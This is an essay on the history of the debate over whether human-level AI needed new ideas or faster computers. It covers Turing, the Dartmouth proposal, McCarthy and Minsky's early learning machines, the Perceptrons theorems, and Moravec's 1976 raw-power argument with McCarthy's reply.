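# The view that human-level AI awaits new ideas rather than faster computers

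## What the founders claimed, 1950 to 2007

Several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) held that computers built decades earlier were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, and that the field only lacked the knowledge of how to program them. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, stated this view most bluntly. He used "human-level AI" to mean programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. Marvin Minsky, who started the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with McCarthy in 1959, said much the same. The English mathematician Alan Turing had written a more careful version before either of them.

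Compute is the amount of calculation a computer can do, or has done, for a task. Before 2000 people usually gave a computer's speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Today they count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the amount of calculation. Symbolic AI is the making of programs whose knowledge and rules people write out in explicit symbols. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the numerical strengths of the connections from data. Training is the one-time calculation that sets those strengths, and inference is running the finished system to get an answer. The founders seldom said whether "fast enough" meant fast enough to run a finished mind, to train one, or to find out how to build one.

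### Turing and the Dartmouth proposers

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered what it would take for a machine to play the game well by the end of the century and wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

Turing thought the hardware of 1950 had too little memory. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". That was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia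 Britannica*. A store of 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of the day, so memory had to grow about a hundredfold, and he expected engineers to manage it.

Turing was less worried about speed. He thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, because their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, which left a margin for losses elsewhere. This comparison of single components ignores the fact that many nerve cells work at the same moment, whereas the computers of the period took one small step at a time. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, pointed out this difference in a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Turing did not estimate how many operations a mind performs in a second,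 so he did not know how large a gap his thousandfold margin had to cover. In his defence, he was aiming only for conversation and had set aside sight, which he thought took up most of the brain's storage.

Turing then estimated how much work it would take to write the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". With no days off, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, roughly the size of the store he had asked for. The calculation treats the missing program as a quantity of labour and doesn't call for a discovery. Turing found the method too slow and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, but here too the obstacle was work whose general form he thought he could see.

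Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) put the matter more sharply. It requested money for ten men to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College, where McCarthy taught mathematics. Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM also signed it, and the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits McCarthy with taking the lead in the writing. Under the first problem on their list, computers, they wrote that the speeds and memories of present machines "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

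The proposers ranked the inability to write programs as a greater obstacle than the limits of the machines, though they allowed that both might be real. Their ranking carries some authority because Rochester was one of the two engineers behind the design of the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. They also distrusted sheer calculation. They observed that one could solve any problem whose answers a machine can check by trying every possible answer in order, but they dismissed this as inefficient and asked for a theory of how much calculation a problem requires. They expected to make quick progress on writing programs, and thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of the large questions, which included the use of language, the forming of abstractions and machines that improve themselves.

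### How the hedge wore off

At the 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, out of his doubts about thinking machines. Minsky, quoted by Muehlhauser, said that the IBM 704, a machine of the mid-1950s, might perhaps be "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He was readier to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce called these nice bets and asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone can do 2.9 million times as many floating-point operations per second as the 704.

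In 1961, even someone sympathetic to the idea that existing hardware was sufficient thought it unlikely. Within about ten years, if Hans Moravec remembers correctly, the idea had become orthodoxy. Moravec is a roboticist who studied under McCarthy, and his own estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain were far higher. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed some theoretical breakthroughs, "humorously 2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

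That joke exists in several versions. The earliest that Muehlhauser could trace appeared in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and specified "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins to come first. He guessed that the work would take between five and 500 years. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates a longer version, with two Maxwells and five Faradays added, to 1978 and takes it as an admission of defeat, though the joke does not read like one. The 1977 wording is the best candidate for McCarthy's own because a reporter printed it at the time, but he evidently retold the joke with different numbers. Its serious point is the order, with genius first and then organised engineering on about a third of the scale of the atomic bomb programme, and it does not mention faster computers.

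McCarthy gave the same diagnosis in *Artificial Intelligence* (1978), a draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia*. He wrote that all existing programs lacked any general view of the world and of actions and events, and that human-level intelligence outside narrow domains was far off until a breakthrough came in this area. He discounted a Northwestern University chess program's win in the 1977 Minnesota open tournament because the program ran on an extremely fast computer and looked at hundreds of thousands of positions before each move. He thought champion play "without excessive computation" would require new ideas.

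McCarthy (2007) stated the view flatly in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers. On whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent, he wrote that some people think both new ideas and much faster computers are necessary, but that in his own opinion "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if people knew how to program them.

The computers McCarthy had in mind date from about 1967 to 1970. Counting back 30 years from the November 2007 revision of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* gives 1977, which is too late. An earlier copy, with a first publication date of 4 April 2000, has the same answer word for word, so McCarthy did not update the "30 years" when he revised the text. He probably wrote a first version in or shortly before 1997, although only the 2000 copy confirms the wording of the answer. The text names the most commonly used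 textbook "in 1997", and an undated copy of *John McCarthy's Home Page*, on which the latest date is December 1997, already links to a piece called "What is AI?", which he wrote for strangers who emailed him questions.

According to Moravec, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from the 1950s until about 1990. This round figure slightly overstates the speed of the earliest machines, but it is adequate for the large mainframes that McCarthy's laboratory used. The ten-year error in the date matters less than one might expect, since an AI laboratory in 1977 had computers roughly as fast as one in 1967. The later date gives a very different answer only if the claim is about the world's fastest computers rather than the ones AI researchers used, because supercomputers improved a great deal in those ten years.

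Minsky arrived at almost the same speed by different reasoning. *Interview with Marvin Minsky* quotes him as saying, "Hardware is not the limiting factor for building an intelligent computer." He added that nobody needs a supercomputer for this, and that a 1 MHz computer is probably faster than the brain and would do the job with the right software. Renato Sabbatini, a Brazilian neuroscientist, compiled the text from scattered conversations while accompanying Minsky through three days of press conferences and interviews in São Paulo in May 1998, so the wording may be less exact than a transcript's. A 1 MHz processor has a million clock ticks a second, and a simple one completes at most about one instruction per tick, often fewer, so Minsky's machine would run at 1 MIPS or somewhat below.

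He gave no derivation for the comparison with the brain. If he was reasoning as Turing had, by comparing a chip's clock rate with a nerve cell's firing rate, the same objection applies. He did explain why he thought the required memory was small. He claimed that a person's common-sense knowledge would fit on one CD-ROM, which holds 650 megabytes, and that ten memorised books would take up no more than one megabyte. He granted that no psychologist had ever tested whether people know more than a CD holds. The CD's capacity is about 5 × 10⁹ binary digits, five times the figure Turing gave nearly half a century earlier.

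Between 1955 and 2000, the claim about computers changed from "may be insufficient" to "were fast enough", and it now referred to old machines rather than current ones. McCarthy still marked the statement as his own opinion, and warned at the start of the text that not everything in it was consensus among researchers. No result in those years had shown that a slow machine could think, though many programs had disappointed. If programs kept failing on faster machines, that would be some evidence for the importance of ideas. But if Moravec is right about the 1 MIPS, AI researchers had almost no faster machines to test this on until about 1990, and a failure on a slow machine could come from a lack of either ideas or speed.

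### Three claims in one sentence

In his answer, McCarthy made one claim about hardware and another about ideas. He and Minsky both drew a third claim from these, about where research effort should go. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false.

On hardware, the founders claimed that an old machine could run a human-level program if someone had it. All their arguments for this concern how much the finished program would have to store and how quickly the machine's parts work. They leave out the computation it might take to produce the program. This was a natural omission for people who expected to write the program themselves. Turing's sixty workers would have written it by hand, and a symbolic program needs no training run. With a system that learns, most of the computation may go into the learning. McCarthy did consider a "child machine" that would improve by reading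 and by experience. He thought that someone would eventually make it work, but that programs could not yet learn much of what a child learns, and he did not ask how much compute the learning would require.

The hardware claim is also hard to test. When a program fails on an old machine, a better program might have succeeded there, and even a task that seems to need an enormous new machine may later turn out to need only a leaner program. McCarthy made testing harder with a rule of interpretation. Whenever computers "use a lot of computation to do as well as people", he wrote, this shows that the program's designers do not understand the intellectual mechanisms the task requires. Under that rule, a machine that equalled people by massive calculation would count as further proof that ideas were missing. The rule may be a good definition of understanding, but anyone who adopts it gives up one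 way of finding out that the hardware claim is wrong. An argument could still challenge the claim by setting a minimum number of operations that any program would need to do the brain's work, and Moravec tried to supply something close to that.

The ideas claim is that people must discover something fundamental before they can write the program. McCarthy attributed this view to most AI researchers. He contrasted them with "a few people" who thought it would be enough to write many more programs of the current kind and assemble vast stores of facts. Those few could fully accept the hardware claim, and Turing's arithmetic, taken by itself, fits their view. Shannon held the ideas claim without the hardware claim. In 1961 he suspected that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might require a type of computer that did not yet exist, one that would take "very penetrating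 insights" to design. He thought that if theorists could solve that problem, the hardware to carry out the solution would probably be available. Two years later he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them.

The claim that we do not know how to program machines to be intelligent changed its meaning over time. In 1950 it mostly meant that the job was large. The Dartmouth proposal described a lack of skill that a good summer's work might begin to fix. By the late 1970s, McCarthy meant that science lacked a discovery on the scale of Einstein's.

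The founders also claimed that researchers and their funders should put their effort into finding ideas. McCarthy used the example of chess, which a Russian colleague had called the fruit fly of AI, meaning that it could serve the field as the insect had served genetics. He complained that competition and commerce had taken over instead, as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies to win races. Minsky told Sabbatini that he knew of no more than five people working on common sense, so there were probably about ten. When Sabbatini asked him when computers would acquire a minimum of it, he said "Never, at the present rate", and blamed the public for not valuing basic research.

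Even if the claims about hardware and ideas are both true, this conclusion follows only if faster machines are of little use in looking for ideas. Someone who thinks that researchers learn mainly by trying things out will want faster machines to help find ideas. Moravec held this view, and in the 1970s he hoped for a growing computer that would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

### Why a missing idea has no date

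According to McCarthy, most AI researchers think the field still lacks some fundamental ideas, and for that reason nobody can predict when machines will reach human-level intelligence. The reasoning is roughly that a forecast requires an estimate of how much work remains and how fast it is going. Turing estimated both for his sixty programmers, and someone who thinks the obstacle is computer speed can make a similar forecast from the trend in computer prices. But nobody can estimate how much work remains, or how fast it is going, for an idea they have not yet had.

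The published forecasts bear him out surprisingly well. In a collection of predictions of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, only three individual forecasts date from between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third, all by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser warns that the collection is not exhaustive.

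At first, several founders expected rapid progress. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Moravec reported that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 in the hope of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the most notorious of the forecasts, but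 it deserves less weight because Minsky denied having said it, other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations, and the article gets Turing's first name wrong.

Those who made these forecasts were not waiting for better computers. Minsky and McCarthy had both signed the Dartmouth proposal, which ranked hardware as the lesser obstacle, and were still hopeful about dates. They later stopped giving dates, but if anything they grew surer of their view of hardware. They had come to think there was more they did not know. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy explained Newell and Simon's optimism by saying that their idea of what had to be done was inadequate. Their General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any sort of problem, treated problem solving as changing one expression into another by a set of permitted steps. Someone who believes he already has the central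 idea can name a date, since only the labour remains. If the idea turns out to cover only a small part of the task, he no longer has grounds for any date. Others in the field had been less sure, and by 1972 many were doubtful. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within twenty years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty.

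McCarthy's claim that the date "cannot be predicted" is stronger than his premise supports. "Five to 500 years" is itself a prediction. It is too wide to plan by, but it rules out next year. He also had some sense of how quickly such ideas arrive. In a short recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the propositional calculus, the simplest part of modern logic, which George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole himself did not invent the predicate calculus that logicians use today. McCarthy said that if AI takes 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it before. These few steps in the history of logic are a poor statistical sample, but anyone who reasons from them is estimating a rate.

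The inference also depends on McCarthy's unstated assumption that calculation cannot replace the missing idea. He knew that in chess it could. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level, he wrote, by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, this meant many millions of times as much computation. He wrote that a machine using brute force and known methods had to look at 200 million positions a second to beat a world champion. Reaching that speed took no new idea about intelligence, and anyone who had known the figure beforehand and had a chart of how fast computers were improving could have roughly predicted the year.

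## Why the founders turned from learning machines to hand-designed programs, 1951 to 1969

Around 1950 McCarthy and Minsky were both graduate students in mathematics at Princeton, and each had a theory of how a machine might learn from its surroundings. Within a few years both had given up their theories and come to expect that people would write the intelligent program by hand. Their reasons bear on whether human-level AI needs faster computers, since a hand-written program needs no training run.

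### Minsky's maze machine

As an undergraduate at Harvard, Minsky pictured the brain as a mass of small relays, each with some probability of passing on a pulse, and supposed that rewards changed those probabilities. In the summer of 1951 he and Dean Edmonds, a physics student who was good at electronics, built a network of this kind. The psychologist George Miller got them a couple of thousand dollars from the Office of Naval Research. The machine, called SNARC (Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator), had about forty artificial neurons and three hundred vacuum tubes, and it stored what it had learned in the positions of forty control knobs.

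An imaginary rat started at one point in the network and had to find its way to another, and an observer could follow its progress on a set of lights. At first it moved at random. When it chose correctly, electric clutches turned the knobs to make the machine more likely to repeat that choice. Minsky and Edmonds drove the clutches with a surplus gyropilot from a B-24 bomber. Much of the wiring was also random, and some part of the machine was usually broken, though this seldom mattered.

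SNARC could learn habits but could not plan. In his 1954 doctoral thesis, Minsky proposed adding a second memory to record what had followed each response, so that a machine could predict the result of an action and avoid a bad one. He hoped that a big enough network with enough memory loops might, by luck, become able to imagine things.

Nearly thirty years later Minsky explained that he had dropped this hope because he concluded that either the idea was a bad one or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build a machine like that. Cost was an obstacle only in the second case, but a serious one. SNARC's grant came to about fifty dollars a neuron, so a million neurons at that price would have cost fifty million dollars. He had also considered simulating the network on a digital computer, but the complexity of the machines put him off, and he thought they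 had too little memory for any interesting learning. The one he had studied at Harvard had about a hundred memory registers, and John von Neumann's at Princeton had a thousand.

By Minsky's own account, a shortage of hardware helped turn him away from learning machines. He also lacked a theory. Rochester did simulate a network of several hundred neurons on an IBM 701, but he came to Dartmouth in 1956 with a cubic foot of printout in which he could not see whether anything was happening. Minsky thought that someone who did not know what to look for might miss signs of learning, and he believed this worry had kept him from using computers himself. A larger machine would have produced more output without solving this problem. Since Minsky never built the larger network, he could not tell whether the idea or the size was at fault.

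### McCarthy's advice taker

McCarthy gave up learning models because he saw no way to express a particular fact about the world in them, a problem unrelated to the size of computers. In his Kyoto Prize lecture, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, he described his first idea as a blind alley. He had treated the brain as a finite automaton, a device that switches among a fixed set of internal states according to its input, and connected it to an environment that was also an automaton. The model brain started with no information about which of many possible environments it was in. As it ran, its state came to depend on the actual one, and McCarthy measured what it had learned by the fall in uncertainty. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled that von Neumann urged him to write this up, but he decided against it because of the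 model's inability to express particular facts.

By the autumn of 1957 McCarthy was convinced that logic was the right way to represent a program's knowledge. In 1958 he wrote "Programs with Common Sense", which proposed a program called the advice taker. It would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and solve problems by deducing new sentences from them. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist already proved theorems, but the rules of thumb that guided its search were part of the program code. McCarthy wanted those rules written as sentences too, so that a person could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things. By his definition, a program with common sense works out, without help, a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows and what anyone tells it.

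His example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with these facts, each as a formula:

- I am at my desk, the desk is at home, and my car is at home. Home and the airport are in the same county.
- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
- Home is walkable, and a person can walk between any two points in a walkable place.
- The county is drivable, and a person who is at the car can drive it between any two points in a drivable place.
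- Someone who has gone to a place is then at that place.
- I want to be at the airport.

The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so the program deduces that I can walk from the desk to the car. The car is at home, home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so I can then drive from the car to the airport. Another rule lets the program combine these results and deduce that walking and then driving will get me to the airport, where I want to be. The final rule is to do the first step of any sequence that leads to something wanted, so the program concludes that I should walk to the car.

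McCarthy worked this out on paper and supplied only the facts the answer required. He did not show how a program that knew a million things would pick out these few, or how it would avoid deducing endless useless truths, such as that the desk is in the county. He expected further sentences of advice to guide the search. Some thirty years later, in the Kyoto lecture, McCarthy conceded that the advice taker, and especially this part of it, was "still far from being immediately realizable".

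In the same paper, McCarthy argued that a program can learn something only if it is first capable of being told it. The argument is that a program must represent a fact in some form to learn it. If the program has no reasonably simple way to represent the fact, experience will not give it one, and if it has such a way, a person should be able to enter the fact directly. This seems right for facts such as where the car is, but it is much less convincing for skills. People learn to recognise faces, though nobody could tell them how, and a network that adjusts thousands of connection strengths may acquire an ability that no teacher could have described to it. McCarthy still wanted programs that learned from experience, but he put representation first, which may be why he did not ask how much compute his child machine would need.

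### Who gets the credit for a win?

Minsky set out a more technical case against simple learning schemes in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He recalled in *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s* that by the early 1960s he had enough ideas about intelligence to attempt a book but did not know enough to write one, so he wrote this long paper instead.

If a chess player makes a million small internal decisions and wins the game, it is hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. A learning system could give each decision a millionth of the credit. This works if the decisions are nearly independent, but Minsky thought that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems. When decisions depend on one another, the result of the game is little help in judging any of them. Minsky quoted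 Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had found a way round part of the difficulty in his program for checkers (draughts). A full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features such as mobility, advancement and control of the centre, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The position on the board then had two scores, one computed directly from its features and one carried back from the positions ahead. The second should be more reliable, because it reflects what happens next. If the direct score was 3 and the look-ahead score was 5, the direct score was too low, and the program adjusted its weights to raise it, giving more weight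 to the features that had counted in the position's favour.

Samuel's program could therefore learn at every move instead of waiting for the end of the game. Minsky called it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability. But people had to choose the features, and the program combined them on one level, as terms in a single sum.

Minsky's contrasting case was R. M. Friedberg's attempt to make a machine write programs. Friedberg's system produced random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and made the individual instructions in successful programs more likely to recur. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, such as combining two stored bits, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction has value only in combination with the instructions around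 it, so credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, which Friedberg's system had no way to find.

Minsky knew about hill-climbing, in which a machine makes small changes to many numbers and moves in the direction that improves its performance. He saw its great advantage, that the effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of quantities adjusted. But he believed that on hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the machine wanders without finding a way to improve. If decisions came in hierarchies, he wrote, and the steps were small enough to be safe, "the running times would become fantastic". This is an argument about computing speed, though Minsky put no figure on it. Much later, the success of networks trained by a form of hill-climbing showed that he had been far too pessimistic, but in 1961 Friedberg's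 results supported his view and he had very little evidence against it.

For hard problems, Minsky recommended analysis over blind search, and he calculated how much it could save. If a problem offers ten choices at each of twenty steps, a blind search may need 10²⁰ trials. If the machine can first find four intermediate goals, it needs only five searches of four steps each, or 5 × 10⁴ trials. A computer that made a million trials a second would take about three million years for the blind search and a twentieth of a second for the other. Even if the machine failed a million times before it found the right intermediate goals, it would still need billions of times fewer trials. This is the best argument the founders had for ranking ideas above hardware, and it holds for any problem that can be divided in this way. It leaves open how a machine is to discover good subgoals, and whether discovering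 them might itself take a great deal of computing.

Minsky also compared the aims of the two research programmes. Network researchers wanted to know how far a machine could get with little built in at the start, while artificial intelligence researchers used all they knew to build the most powerful systems they could, with "very little concern for what hardware" would be the minimum needed. He expected networks would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed systems.

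### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known network researcher was Frank Rosenblatt, who had been at school with Minsky. At the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory he built the perceptron, a machine for recognising shapes. It had a grid of 400 photocells and 512 detector units, each with up to forty randomly wired connections to the photocells. The detectors fed response units, and training changed only the strengths of the connections between the two. Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of these strengths would do a task, a simple error-correcting procedure would find one. Minsky did not believe this at first, but it turned out to be mathematically correct. Minsky and Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, worked for four years on the question of which tasks had such a setting, and published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

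The simplest failure involves one response unit connected straight to two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and gives 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
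- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. By the first condition t is not negative, so 2t is at least as large as t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights satisfy all four.

A perceptron escapes this proof if it has a detector d that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2d is then 1 for exclusive-or's two positive cases and 0 for the others. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the picture the detectors have to cover. To decide parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd, at least one detector must cover the whole picture. Suppose a perceptron could decide parity on n points with detectors that each depended on at most k of them. Parity depends only on how many points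 are lit, so the perceptron would still be right if the points were shuffled, and so would the average of all the shuffled versions. In that average, the sum is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number m of lit points. It must be above the threshold for every odd m from 0 to n and not above it for any even m. A polynomial that changes sides n times has degree at least n, so k cannot be less than n.

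They reached a similar result for connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. As the picture grows, the number of points that at least one detector must cover grows without limit. Three long parallel bars show why detectors that each cover only a small area fail. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, and the figure is in one piece only if the two links go different ways. If no detector covers both ends, each end contributes separately to the sum, and the perceptron must again compute exclusive-or, with the two ends as its inputs. An ordinary program can easily solve the problem by starting at one point of the figure, spreading to neighbouring points, and checking at the end whether it has missed any.

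These theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable connections on top of fixed detectors. They do not rule out networks with several layers, which can compute parity with units that look at only a few signals each, by combining the points in pairs and then combining the results. Nobody then had a good way to train the lower layers, because it was hard to tell which inner units had caused a wrong answer. This was another form of the credit-assignment problem. Minsky and Papert intuitively judged that the extension to several layers would be "sterile", but left the question open for research. Many readers mistook their judgement for a theorem.

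### Did the book end network research?

Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had come out before 1969, that *Perceptrons* put a stop to them, and that ten years passed before another significant one appeared. He thought this was because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do, and he came to think of the book as overkill. Papert (1988) was more ironic. He described the standard version of events as a romantic story in which cybernetics had two daughter sciences, one natural and one artificial, and he himself played a part.

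Historians have mostly given the book a smaller role. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributed the official reading, that researchers had to abandon networks, to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funds and authority. Olazaran found that researchers themselves interpreted the debate in several ways. His earlier *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) treats the training of multilayer networks as the part that held up the rest, and describes how three separate projects ended: Rosenblatt's, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford, and one at the Stanford Research Institute.

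The timing also counts against the simple story that a 1969 book ended the lead of network research. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, citation analysis shows that network research was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but that researchers cited it much less in the 1970s and 1980s. If its lead ended in the early 1960s, the book cannot have ended it. Symbolic researchers also held strong positions. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres for AI, and all four were among the eleven people who won computing's Turing Award in its first decade. In the received version, which Triple Ampersand (2020) sets out in order to examine it, the book even caused a decade and a half without AI research. That cannot be true, because symbolic AI was flourishing in that period. Most probably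 the book confirmed a decline already under way and made it respectable to stay out of network research.

### How the method made the machines look adequate

After *Perceptrons*, the MIT laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* stated the group's view that thinking rests on "symbolic descriptions" of many kinds of knowledge. Programs that used such descriptions ran tolerably well on the computers of the 1960s. In 1961 a program by Minsky's student James Slagle solved 84 of 86 calculus problems on an IBM 7090, about as fast as an MIT freshman. Thomas Evans's 1963 program solved geometric analogy puzzles about as well as an intelligent high-school student, using nearly all of a memory of about a million bits.

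Memory then cost about a dollar a bit. Minsky had thought his early idea might need up to a million neurons. If each had as many connections as Rosenblatt's detectors, the network would have had forty million connections, and even at one bit per connection its memory would have cost forty million dollars. A reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay about the dispute, argued in a comment that circuits posed the same problem. Early computers were affordable because they reused one small arithmetic unit, whereas a network in hardware needs a great many parts working at once. The comment offers no measurements, but its reasoning agrees with Minsky's recollection of what he could not afford.

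Slagle and Evans themselves decided which features mattered and which methods their programs would try. The founders had programs like these in mind when they judged computers fast enough. Minsky, at least, had chosen that kind of program partly because computers were too small for learning machines, so his later confidence in old hardware is weaker evidence than it seems. McCarthy's confidence isn't weakened in this way, because he would have objected to learning models on a machine of any size.

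Even programs with hand-written knowledge could need more computation than the machines could provide. In 1969 Cordell Green used a general theorem prover to reason about actions in the logic McCarthy had developed by then, and he and his colleagues found that it searched too much to be practical. McCarthy thought this was because they had no way to give the program facts that would control the search, but he had no proposal for how to do it.

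## Moravec's case for raw power and McCarthy's reply, 1976 to 1998

McCarthy (1974), in *Computer Controlled Cars*, proposed an automatic chauffeur that would watch the road through a television camera. He thought the computers of the time had enough speed and memory, and that the job would take about the power of a PDP-10, the machine most AI laboratories used. A computer of that power filled a large van and cost at least 400,000 dollars, but he expected ordinary progress to solve both problems. He thought programming, which he called "the pacing item", would take longest, and that visual pattern recognition would be its most intricate part.

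His laboratory had an experimental vehicle, the Stanford Cart, which could already follow a white line. Moravec's job as a student was to make it find its own way among obstacles. Although his programs computed only what the task required, they took several minutes to process each television frame. He often had to run tens of frames, which took hours, to find out whether a change had helped. Some changes he was almost certain would help, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, would have stretched a test to days or weeks.

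### A million PDP-10s

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, finished on 12 May 1976, Moravec (1976) argued that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too slow, and that the shortage of power was misdirecting their work. He compared AI with flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, whereas with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined the theory of lift after gaining some experience with bad aeroplanes. Similarly, he thought, researchers with fast computers could try competing schemes and use the results to improve them. The first programs would be clumsy and wasteful, but they would help researchers design later ones.

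Moravec estimated the shortfall in computing power in two ways, the first for vision alone. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated a picture as a million points. The cells that apply one simple operation to the picture, such as sharpening its edges, occupy about a thousandth of the thickness of the visual cortex, so he supposed that the visual system applies a thousand operations to each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

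The second estimate covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change state once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10¹² binary digits of change a second. A PDP-10's limit, by a similar count of the states it could reach, was about 10⁷ a second. The ratio is four million, which he rounded to "about a million". In a 1978 revision, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec presented the million as a figure he had derived in two ways. The two estimates agree less closely than that suggests, because one is for sight and the other for the whole brain.

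Moravec also thought the gap could close in about ten years. He estimated that 1,000 dollars would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that costs would fall a thousandfold in a decade. By 1986, a million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such machines. This forecast was far off, since by his own later figures 1 MIPS in a cheap personal computer cost 1,000 dollars in 1990.

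### McCarthy's comments

McCarthy replied within three weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), about a page long and in a file dated 29 May, questioned whether more computing power was either sufficient or necessary for human-level AI. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He added that present computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

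In his next comment, McCarthy wrote that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase. This is consistent with his opening, since a faster machine that isn't strictly necessary may still be the quickest way to learn how to do without it. But it concedes most of what Moravec wanted in practice, which was faster machines so that researchers could make progress sooner. Moravec didn't need to show that a slow machine could never think.

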